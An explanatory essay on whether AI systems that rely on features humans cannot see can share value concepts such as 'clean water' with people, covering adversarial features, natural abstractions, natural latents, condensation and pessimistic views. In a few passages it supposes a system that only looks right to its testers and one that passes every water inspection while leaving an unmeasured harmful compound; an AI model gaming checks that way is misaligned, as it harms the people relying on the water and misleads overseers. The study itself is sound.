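# Whether AI systems that pick out different features of the world can share value concepts with humans

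## What it means to use the same word for different features

Many AI systems learn to apply words from large numbers of examples that people have already sorted. Training adjusts the system until it sorts the examples as people did. The system may then apply a term such as "safe" or "clean water" to nearly the same things as people do, while relying on different patterns to decide when the term applies. Humans may be unable to see or name some of those patterns. Whether the people and the system then share a concept is a question for machine learning, cognitive science and the philosophy of language. The question also matters in practice because people use words to tell AI systems what they want.

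Most discussion of AI alignment concerns value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines first need concepts similar enough that talking to a machine works as well as talking to a person. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The classifier gives the right answers as long as every wolf in the pictures stands in snow and nothing else does.

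### Features, representations and concepts

A feature is a pattern in the input, or a variable computed from it, that a system can use to tell cases apart. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. How furry the animal in a picture looks and a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values that nobody has a name for are both features. If there are two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and f has an average of zero and a variance of one, the feature is useful to the extent that E[y·f(x)], the average of the label multiplied by the feature, is above zero, whether or not people can recognize the feature.

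Researchers in interpretability, who try to identify what a model's internal states encode and do, use the word "feature" in several senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in a network's activation space and the nodes of circuits among the things it may refer to. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves it for internal structures that correspond to a concept people can interpret. A wider sense is better here, because that last definition would settle the question in advance by ruling out features that are foreign to people.

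*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a distinction that philosophers of mind have long drawn between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that encodes an input, and its content, the thing in the world that the state stands for. Two systems could encode the same content, such as lead in the water, in vehicles that look nothing alike, just as two people can write the same number in Roman and Arabic numerals.

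A concept is a capacity to sort cases and reason about the resulting category, and it usually goes with a word. Someone who has the concept of clean water can classify samples, and can also infer that clean water is suitable for a baby's bottle and that a dead rat in the tank would spoil it. A label marks a single case as "clean" or "not clean" without recording the reasons. The extension of a word is the set of all cases to which it applies. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) contrasts this with the properties that define a concept, which logicians call its intent. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" have the same extension, though one person may check the sides with a ruler and another the angles with a protractor.

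Few everyday words have definitions as sharp as that of "triangle". Otsuka recalls Wittgenstein's example of games, where football and Tetris seem to share no defining property but belong to the same category through a network of overlapping resemblances. Words like "safe" express value concepts, which are used to judge something good, bad, acceptable or harmful, and "safe" is surely closer to "game" than to "triangle".

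### How a network comes to rely on a pattern

A statistician who models heart disease may start with a table of fifty columns and keep only age, blood pressure and smoking. Statisticians call this feature selection, and it leaves a list that anyone can read. In early AI, the builders of expert systems, programs that applied rules to stored knowledge, similarly had to learn from human specialists which attributes mattered. Otsuka counts this among the main obstacles of the period.

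A modern neural network learns its features in training instead of being given such a list. An image classifier starts from raw pixels, and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, typically start out random. At each step of training, the network produces an output for an image, and the training program compares that output with the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many steps, the network computes whatever combinations of pixels predict the label. This is feature selection in a wider sense, because the network comes to use the patterns that lower the error and ignore others, whether or not anyone chose them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

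"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The researchers altered each photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but an existing classifier took it for a different class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a human. Yet a fresh network trained on it got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right when the new classes had been picked at random. It got 43.7% right when they had been assigned by a fixed rule, so that every picture of one class received the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. The 43.7% is the more telling result, because under the fixed rule a network that relied on the visible patterns would have learned to give wrong answers. The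 near-invisible alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

Not every strange mistake is a sign of a hidden feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that work through predictive patterns from what it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

A system can rely on the wrong patterns even when people can see them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already believed to be cancerous. The ink predicted the label very well, but it would be missing from photographs of lesions that no doctor had examined yet.

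### Clean water

Suppose that a person and a system each judge the same 10,000 designs for water-treatment plants, and that their verdicts fall out as follows.

| | Person: clean | Person: not clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: clean | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| System: not clean | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

They agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 designs, or 99%. Two judges who each accepted half the designs at random would agree on about 50%, so chance does not explain this much agreement.

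Several explanations fit the table. Perhaps both the person and the system judge designs by the contaminants left in the treated water, and the 100 disagreements are borderline designs on which the same person might change their mind from day to day. Or perhaps only the person judges by contaminants, and the system checks only whether the design includes a fine filter and a chlorine stage. Most of the designs treat river water in which microbes are the main danger, so plants with both parts nearly always deliver clean water. In that case, the 50 designs that only the system accepts have both parts but draw on wells containing dissolved arsenic, which neither the filter nor the chlorine removes. The 50 that only the person accepts kill microbes with ultraviolet light instead of chlorine.

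If the filter-and-chlorine story is true, the 99% agreement depends a good deal on the mix of designs. If the pair judged 10,000 plants for arsenic-bearing wells, all with a fine filter and a chlorine stage, their agreement would drop to zero. If half the designs were of that kind and half were ordinary, they would agree on about half. The difference between their criteria would matter even more if the system began to search for designs that scored well by its own criterion.

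*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a real case close to this. The researchers trained several networks to answer questions about pictures, such as whether the man to the right of the hammer is wearing glasses. For each network they computed the input gradient, a list of how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, and they penalised each pair of networks by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. The penalty is zero only when the two networks respond to unrelated changes in the input. This training produced three networks that gave identical answers on most of the data but relied on different visual clues.

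### Four separate questions

Asking whether the person and the system "mean the same" by "clean" combines four questions. Do they use the same features? Do they sort cases alike among the kinds that training, testing or comparison has covered? Do they sort other kinds of case alike? Does the system act on the concept at all?

The table does not show which features a system uses. To find out, someone has to look inside the system or change its inputs and see how its verdicts change. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising an object, and compared the marks with the regions that influenced image classifiers. In the best-matching network, the two maps shared about half their variance. Networks that classified more accurately matched people less well, so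 at least in vision, greater accuracy does not guarantee more shared features.

The table does show how the two sort cases within the familiar range, but even there the headline figure overstates their similarity. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, observe that people and models look well matched on clear pictures partly because neither makes many mistakes. When they compared the mistakes on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures, people agreed with each other more than with any model. So the 100 disputed water designs deserve more attention than the 9,900 undisputed ones.

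Agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. The networks scored equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on, but behaved differently on tests of other conditions, in fields including medical imaging and language processing. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) explains the old philosophical puzzle behind this. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so a learner cannot work out from the examples alone which word to apply to later emeralds. Quine replied that evolution has fitted humans to notice the similarities that helped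 their ancestors survive. Neural networks have no such ancestry, although they do learn from data that people have chosen and labelled.

The same difficulty arises with value words. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three leading language models reached only moderate agreement when judging whether answers in hard cases complied with the same written principles. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the principles and their wording differently.

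A system can sort things by a concept without acting on it. An engineer could train a system to recognise clean designs perfectly and then set it to choose the cheapest. Williams and colleagues illustrate the general point by noting that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, though the proposition is the same. A system may even encode information that has no effect on its behaviour. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) describes internal features that reliably track a language model's errors, and suppressing the ones that tracked only errors made no measurable difference to the model's accuracy. Other interventions might find an effect, but finding a concept encoded in a system is not enough to show that it guides what the system does.

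Whether two systems use the same feature and whether they sort cases the same way are separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible. A ruler test for equal sides and a protractor test for equal angles always pick out the same triangles, though they measure different features. Two inspectors who read the same lead meter but apply different limits use the same feature and sort samples differently. Which combination is enough for a shared concept depends on what one takes a concept to be.

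### Patterns outside the human range

A pattern can lie outside the human range because people cannot perceive it, even if they can describe it. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels of a photograph. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that these traces correlate with subject matter in large image collections (football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land) and that networks use this correlation. To test the cause, they recompressed a training set with 22 different combinations of JPEG settings and tied each object category to one combination, with varying strength. The stronger the tie, the better the networks did on test pictures compressed in the same way, but with strong ties they did worse on ordinary test pictures. People don't sort objects by compression setting, but they can understand what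 the networks were doing.

People can also learn to perceive features they used to miss. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, cite an earlier network trained on almost 1.8 million photographs of the retina. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, chosen at random, it could identify which was which about 97% of the time. Ophthalmologists had been unable to do this better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for features that a network had helped to uncover. The ophthalmologists began no better than laypeople and improved by a very large margin.

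More radically, a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model represents and uses any distinctions that people cannot adequately interpret, and if so, which. They exclude ideas that people were unlikely to think of but grasp as soon as someone states them. Researchers might know where in the network such a distinction sits, when it is active and how altering it changes the model's behaviour, and still be unable to say what it is about. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a stricter standard, counting machine concepts as alien only if they resist translation even after effort and good explanation.

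It is an open question whether any current system has such concepts. Pierucci and colleagues show that the possible ways of dividing up an idealised network's internal states outnumber all finite descriptions. But most of those divisions are arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and the proof does not show that a trained network relies on any division that people could not express. The near-invisible patterns in the CIFAR-10 experiment are hard to classify. Buckner asks whether patterns of that sort are real properties of things that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect, or by-products of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. Such by-products can also help with prediction.

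There are four main answers to whether people and machines can share concepts. The first is that the world leads different learners to the same concepts. The second is that people and machines will use the same words for different concepts, which will hide the difference. The third is that they can share a concept without sharing features. The fourth is that concepts must be aligned before values, whichever of the other three is right.

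## The view that the world leads different learners to the same concepts

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has made the most developed case for this view, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that these summaries are usually much smaller than a full description, that they match the objects and categories people already think in, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same ones. If so, a person and an AI system that learned about water separately might both form something like the concept of arsenic concentration.

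### What matters far away

A complete description of a tree would give the position of every molecule in it. Someone fifty metres away has no use for most of that, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out any trace of where a particular molecule was. The tree's height and shape still make a difference at that distance. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but only its rotation angle affects the rest of the gearbox. Billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed, but Wentworth points out that controlling perhaps a dozen is enough to get the same speed every time. In a set of slides, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

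Much of the detail disappears because of chaos. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth gives the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's path. At that rate, an error of one nanometre grows to several centimetres after 26 collisions. But the number of balls stays the same however often they collide, and so does their total energy if none is lost.

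Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this. If an object is surrounded by nested shells, any influence it has on the outside world has to cross each of them. Information lost between one shell and the next never comes back, so only information that survives the crossings almost perfectly reaches distant places.

Brains and neural networks have far too little capacity to simulate the world molecule by molecule. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that they need summaries to predict distant events without moving huge amounts of information around. Physics determines which information reaches distant places, so different learners should end up with much the same summaries.

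He also appeals to the way children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million bits, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A child who began with no preference among these ways would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to learn the word "apple". Real children need one or two, so they must have strong expectations about which categories words stand for. This doesn't settle where the expectations come from. If they come from evolution, as Quine thought, machines need not share them.

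Wentworth acknowledges in the interview that a system could perform well without using shared concepts. It could encrypt its inputs, do all its work on the encrypted data and decrypt the result. Its performance would be perfect, but nothing inside it would be recognisable. He thinks training favours solutions that keep working when the data or the system's own weights change a little, and he expects this to produce convergence. This is plausible, but he had no theorem to show it.

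In an early test on a simulated network of randomly linked variables, Wentworth found that the information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about three to ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim about small summaries but reveals little about human concepts, because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network.

### A guarantee of translation

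Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of the argument precise in *Natural Latents*. Two models can make identical predictions with entirely different inner workings, a problem they associate with Quine. They therefore ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements from two places, and assign the same probability to every combination of values. But each agent explains the measurements with its own latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model. So far, nothing requires Alice's latent, A, to resemble Bob's latent, B.

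A latent L mediates between the observations if it accounts for all the dependence between them. Anyone who knows L then learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) · P(X₂ | L)

The unknown bias of a loaded die, for instance, mediates between its rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that A and B both mediate, because a good model should explain why its observations are correlated.

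A latent L is redundant if either observation, X₁ or X₂, is enough on its own to work it out, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, insofar as every patch shows the colour. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

The main step in the proof is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose that B mediates and that some quantity R is redundant. Once the value of B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal R. If R takes a certain value with probability p, the probability that both calculations give that value is p × p, because they are independent, and it is also p, because they always agree. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of B, and anyone who knows B can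 work out R.

The translation theorem follows. If A is natural, it is redundant, so B determines it, whatever mediator Bob has chosen. Conversely, suppose A is guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it, so A must be computable from X₁. He could also use X₂, so A must be computable from X₂ as well. That makes A redundant, and A mediates by assumption, so A is natural. Alice can therefore guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

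The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in labelling.

Real observations rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

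### A gas and a tank of water

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are well separated, the detailed state of either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. A physicist with an entirely different theory of heat would still have a variable that determined the temperature, provided the theory predicted the chunks equally well and fully explained the dependence between them.

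The same goes for a well-stirred tank of water with an unknown amount of arsenic in it. At 10 micrograms per litre, a one-litre sample from either end holds about 8 × 10¹⁶ arsenic atoms, so two such samples differ by chance by only a few parts in a billion. Either sample reveals the concentration. If arsenic is the only thing that varies from tank to tank, someone who knows the concentration can learn nothing more about one sample from the other. A person may think in micrograms per litre while an AI system uses an unnamed internal variable. If the system predicts the samples as well as the person does, and its variable explains all the dependence between the two samples, then the arsenic concentration can be worked out from that variable.

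A real tank also has a temperature, a salt content and perhaps some microbes, which both samples share. The arsenic concentration alone is then no longer a mediator, and the natural latent is the whole list of shared properties. But the concentration is still redundant, so any mediator still determines it. Any mediator also determines whether the water meets a fixed rule based on the list, such as "less than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre and no cholera bacteria", unless the tank is so close to the limit that the two samples might fall on different sides of it. A system that models the tank well therefore has the information it needs to apply a person's rule for clean water.

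It does not follow that the system applies that rule when it uses the word "clean". The system described earlier checks only whether a treatment plant has a fine filter and a chlorine stage. Two samples from such a plant will still have matching arsenic levels, and the list of parts does not explain why, so the system's criterion is not a mediator and the theorem does not cover it. The system might even have an excellent model of arsenic without using that model in its verdicts.

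### Other sensors, missing latents and secret codes

The theorem applies only to observations that appear in both agents' models. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of such shared observations. Suppose the system has an extra sensor that records how each water sample glows under ultraviolet light. The theorem's guarantee would not cover a latent that explains only the glow. People could extend the guarantee by reading the sensor themselves and learning to predict its output as well as the system does. This is feasible for one sensor but much less so for millions of simultaneous readings.

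An observer's concepts also depend on where the observer is. Wentworth's interviewer, Daniel Filan, brought up a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that the broadcast is a natural abstraction for the region that the beam reaches. Two observers in different beams could therefore each have a natural concept that the other lacks. Wentworth doesn't think such gaps will usually be permanent. People who have never seen snow recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they encounter it, and he expects that people could learn most of the unfamiliar concepts that AI systems have. He makes an exception for systems so large that their summaries would not fit in a human brain.

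Making the same predictions is also a hard condition to meet. Networks like those that D'Amour and colleagues trained meet it at most on familiar kinds of input, so the guarantee doesn't extend beyond those.

There may be no natural latent to find even when two agents share all their observations and make the same predictions about them. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the arsenic levels in two wells in the same district, and each equals a general level for the district plus an independent local deviation. Alice uses the district level as her latent to explain the correlation between the wells. Bob uses the first well's level as his, which the theorem allows. Their predictions are identical, but neither can work out the other's latent from their own. The district level mediates between the two wells, but it isn't redundant, because it can't be determined from either well alone.

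If the agents instead compare one group of 500 wells with another, the average of either group gives the district level quite precisely, so the district level is an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell similarly split 1,000 rolls of a die into two halves. Whether a concept is sure to translate can thus depend on how the agents group their observations, and the theorem assumes that they agree on a grouping.

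A translation may also exist but be extremely hard to find. In the extreme case of the system that encrypts everything it takes in, the internal states may determine the arsenic concentration exactly, but nobody without the key could work it out. The theorem measures missing information in bits and leaves out the computation needed to extract it. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and say that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. The result therefore gives interpretability researchers a reason to expect that there is something to find in a model that predicts well, but no method for finding it.

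The theorem also does not prove that learners will adopt natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so it suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It also contains everything that the observations redundantly share, so it suits a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails. They regard the success of human language and the similarities between neural networks, including those reported in work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as evidence that convergence is common in practice.

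### Condensation

Wentworth and Lorell compare one latent variable with another, but people have thousands of concepts that build on each other. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he set out in a 2025 paper, deals with whole systems of latent variables.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Once a visitor has asked all their questions, a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks want to organize the notebooks so that they fetch as little text as possible. If the questions concern fluid mechanics and population dynamics, a separate notebook on differential equations with both tags saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice when a visitor asks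 about both subjects.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose two bottles are filled from one tank, and three fair coin tosses decide whether the tank is contaminated and whether each bottle gets a red or a blue cap. Fully describing one bottle takes two bits, and describing both takes three. With one notebook per bottle, a visitor who asks about both bottles must read four bits, because the state of the tank is recorded twice. With one notebook for the tank and one for each cap, the same visitor reads three bits, and a visitor who asks about a single bottle still reads two. These are the smallest possible numbers, and Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect when it reaches the minimum for every set of questions.

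He proved that any two arrangements that are nearly perfect for the same questions must approximately correspond. Two people who organise the same material well will therefore form concepts that can be translated into each other, even if they have never met.

Two systems' concepts can correspond without matching one to one. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) describes conditions under which the latents of two systems pair off one to one. Under weaker conditions, a small group of latents in one system determines each latent in the other. He illustrates this with a random walk, a path that moves up or down at each step depending on a coin toss. Two people divide the path at different points and record its position at each of their own points. None of their entries match, but a few of one person's entries are enough to estimate any of the other's with fair confidence.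 If human and machine concepts are related in this way, a machine's counterpart of the word "safe" might be a handful of variables, none of which means "safe" by itself.

Condensation also differs from the theory of natural latents in the information it covers. A natural latent captures what all the observations have in common, while a condensation also includes information that only some of them share and details that belong to just one, like the colour of a cap. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is a single correct way to represent the world, and he would rather explain how minds can have concepts in common without one. Demski notes, however, that the mathematics so far does pick out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, wherever its conditions hold.

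Those conditions are hard to meet. Demski writes that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Eisenstat himself wants less artificial examples. The strongest versions of his result require concepts to operate on clearly different scales, but even in an ordinary view of a tree, a branch can be nearly as large as the whole tree. The agreement also depends on the list of questions. If people mostly ask whether water will make anyone ill, and a system has learned to answer questions about what a treatment plant costs to run, both can organise their knowledge perfectly and still share few concepts.

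### Values and the things people value

Learners that share concepts of trees and temperatures may not share concepts of values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers whether AI systems might come to share human values without any special effort. He points out that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it could predict everything they did, but nobody could locate the values in it or set a machine to pursue them. He hoped that neural networks would be different, because some of them represent trees by a single neuron or a simple direction in their activation space. If they represented human values as simply, engineers could locate those too.

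Wentworth anticipates an objection that goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors' genes spread. Wentworth answers that trees are also the product of a messy evolutionary history, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction because it summarises what we can learn from one tree about others far away. In his view, "human" is natural for the same reason, and humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

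In 2020 Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Further training on data about what people want would then have to lead the system to act on that representation. Such data are always an imperfect record of human values. If they are too precise, the system may learn to predict how people produce the ratings, including their mistakes. If they are too poor, it may never pick out the values. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first one did. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and maybe half that in the long run. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only looked right to the people testing it.

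Wentworth later said that the essay had explained an important distinction poorly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. In the 2022 interview, his examples were his trousers, windows and trees. He said that the 70% had really been for this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis together, and raised it to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, partly because values differ so much between distant cultures. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

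The distinction matters a good deal for value words. The amount of arsenic in water is an input to the judgment of whether it is safe, but how much is too much also depends on human bodies and on how people weigh the risk of illness against the cost of treatment. A system could share people's concept of the amount exactly and still lack any concept of "too much". So even if Wentworth's 85% is about right, it mostly concerns the things that value words are about.

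### Too many natural abstractions

There may also be so many natural abstractions that people and machines settle on different ones. In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that each subject has a unique set of them. A machine would be certain to use the same abstractions as people only if the stronger claim were true, and he thought rival schools in science counted against it.

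Another commenter cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. The navigators and anthropologists were thinking about voyages across the same sea, but some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, even though it is sometimes imaginary, and the navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above.

Wentworth replied that the available abstractions are approximately discrete. Different people may use different ones, as an islander near the equator may have no concept of snow. But no natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "snow" without being the same as it, so a few examples are enough to show which one a speaker means. He compared this to a chart on which the points fall into six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. Different sorting methods might produce six clumps, three columns or two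 rows, but none will produce a smooth range of groupings in between. On this view, people's needs and values affect which abstractions they use but not which ones are available.

The reply works best where things fall into clumps. Arsenic concentrations don't clump on either side of a legal limit. A limit of 11 micrograms per litre is nearly the same as one of 10 for most purposes, but each gives a slightly different concept of clean water. Wentworth might treat the limit as a rough proxy for a more natural concept, as he does with the old American rule that landowners owned the sky above their land, which the courts had to revise once there were aeroplanes. But that more natural concept may be "harmful to drink", and harm also rises gradually with the dose. "Justice" may be an even harder case. One commenter argued that it depends on inherited social instincts with a long and partly accidental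 history, and doubted that there were only a few alternatives.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has also objected that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* responds that some abstractions are more natural than others, in that efficient learning methods favour them more strongly, and that AI systems will tend to use the most natural ones. For human values, the essay suggests, the most natural candidate is a minimal model of what different versions of those values have in common. A reader objected that this concedes the point, because the machine would then learn something other than the values people want it to pursue. When asked what use such a model would be, the author answered that a powerful system could safely pursue it, but gave no argument for this. If the minimal model of "clean" included only what every reasonable standard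 agrees on, it would settle the easy cases and leave the disputed ones open.

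## The view that shared words will hide different concepts

Pessimists about shared concepts accept that an AI system can learn to say "safe" or "clean" where people would. They expect the match to hold in ordinary cases but fail where the system knows more, or can do more, than anyone allowed for during its training. Because everyone still uses the same word, people may not notice the difference until it does harm.

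### When the world gains a dimension

*The Problem of Alien Concepts* (Sotala, 2015) contains an early version of this worry. Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on Peter Gärdenfors's theory that a concept is a region in a space whose axes are qualities people can experience, such as temperature or weight. "Blue", for example, is a region in a space with axes for hue, saturation and brightness. Gärdenfors thinks that most of the effort in learning new concepts goes into acquiring new axes. Children under about five confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Once they have separate axes for volume and height, dividing up the space is comparatively easy.

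Sotala then imagines a system that starts with human concepts and gains a dimension that people lack, perhaps from a new kind of sensor. He compares it to an inhabitant of a flat world, where a rectangle marks a forbidden area, who discovers height. The old concept does not determine whether the ban covers the space above the rectangle, because nobody had height in mind when they drew it. In general, something can meet every criterion people have set and still differ along the new dimension in a way they would object to if they knew about it.

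Suppose that people define clean water by limits on arsenic, bacteria and twenty other measurements. An AI system finds a cheap treatment that meets all of these limits but leaves behind a compound that nobody has ever measured. The water counts as clean by the agreed criteria, but it may not be safe to drink.

### Concepts as tools

In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Sotala argues that minds have concepts as tools for getting what they value. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how a learner discovers which actions bring rewards. The theory distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, usually with a discount for delay. A state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value if it leads to one that does.

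Such a learner benefits from grouping states of similar value, even when they look different. Sotala's example is a 2015 DeepMind system that matched or beat human players on 29 of 49 Atari games. When it played *Space Invaders*, its internal states for two screens tended to be close together if the screens had similar value, even if they looked quite different, and further apart if the screens looked alike but differed in value.

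If concepts are tools in this sense, learners with different rewards have reason to draw the boundaries of their concepts differently. People need a concept for water that won't make them ill, while a system whose rewards depend on inspections has more use for a concept for water that passes them. The two concepts pick out the same water as long as the inspections are good.

Sotala proposes redefining a concept by going back to what it was for. When aeroplanes made height relevant to owning land, people could ask which new definition would best serve what they already cared about. High flights did landowners no harm, and asking each of them for permission would have made flying nearly impossible. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location may not be fundamental still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because she still wants to stay healthy and see friends. Sotala hopes that an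 AI system could also redefine its old concepts in whatever way brings the most reward, with the reward still defined over its old model of the world. A system instructed to stay in a box would then still follow that instruction after a discovery in quantum mechanics changed its concept of location.

Sotala admits that he has no rigorous account of how to do this. When a reader objected that the difficulty now lies in specifying the right rewards at the start, he agreed that this was a key problem. In the clean-water case, for example, if the reward depends only on the 22 agreed measurements, the unknown compound doesn't affect it, so the system has no reason to revise its concepts. The remedy works only if the reward also covers something that the compound would affect, such as people's health.

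In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles argues that people revise their concepts when they meet a strange enough situation, and that data without any values in them can't show how, because people's values guide the revision. Miles is objecting to a plan some researchers have for avoiding teaching values to a system. They would train it on factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and let people use its answers to decide which plans to approve. Miles's argument is not a proof, and it has less force against systems that learn from ordinary human writing, which is full of value judgments.

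Sotala is only partly a pessimist. He notes that people also form concepts out of curiosity and through automatic learning that has little to do with rewards. Language models also do much of their learning by predicting text, which favors tracking human distinctions regardless of the rewards they receive later. In a paper that MIRI announced in December 2014, a few months before these posts, he argued that the human brain seems to generate its concepts by a fairly limited set of rules, so engineers might be able to build systems that learn similar concepts.

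### Drives that fit the training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, are much more pessimistic. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that human values depend on accidents of primate history. They guess that our ancestors learned to predict each other by using their own brains as a template. This machinery was never fully separate from their own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, can't take the same shortcut because the network has no toes, no sense of pain and no human-like brain to use as a template.

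Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them loyalties in exact proportion to kinship, and no general kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares think values also depend on accidents of culture. They believe that Christian universalism played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that humanity would inevitably have ended it without that influence. They also don't expect much from raising an AI system like a child, because the effects of a culture depend on the kind of brain it acts on.

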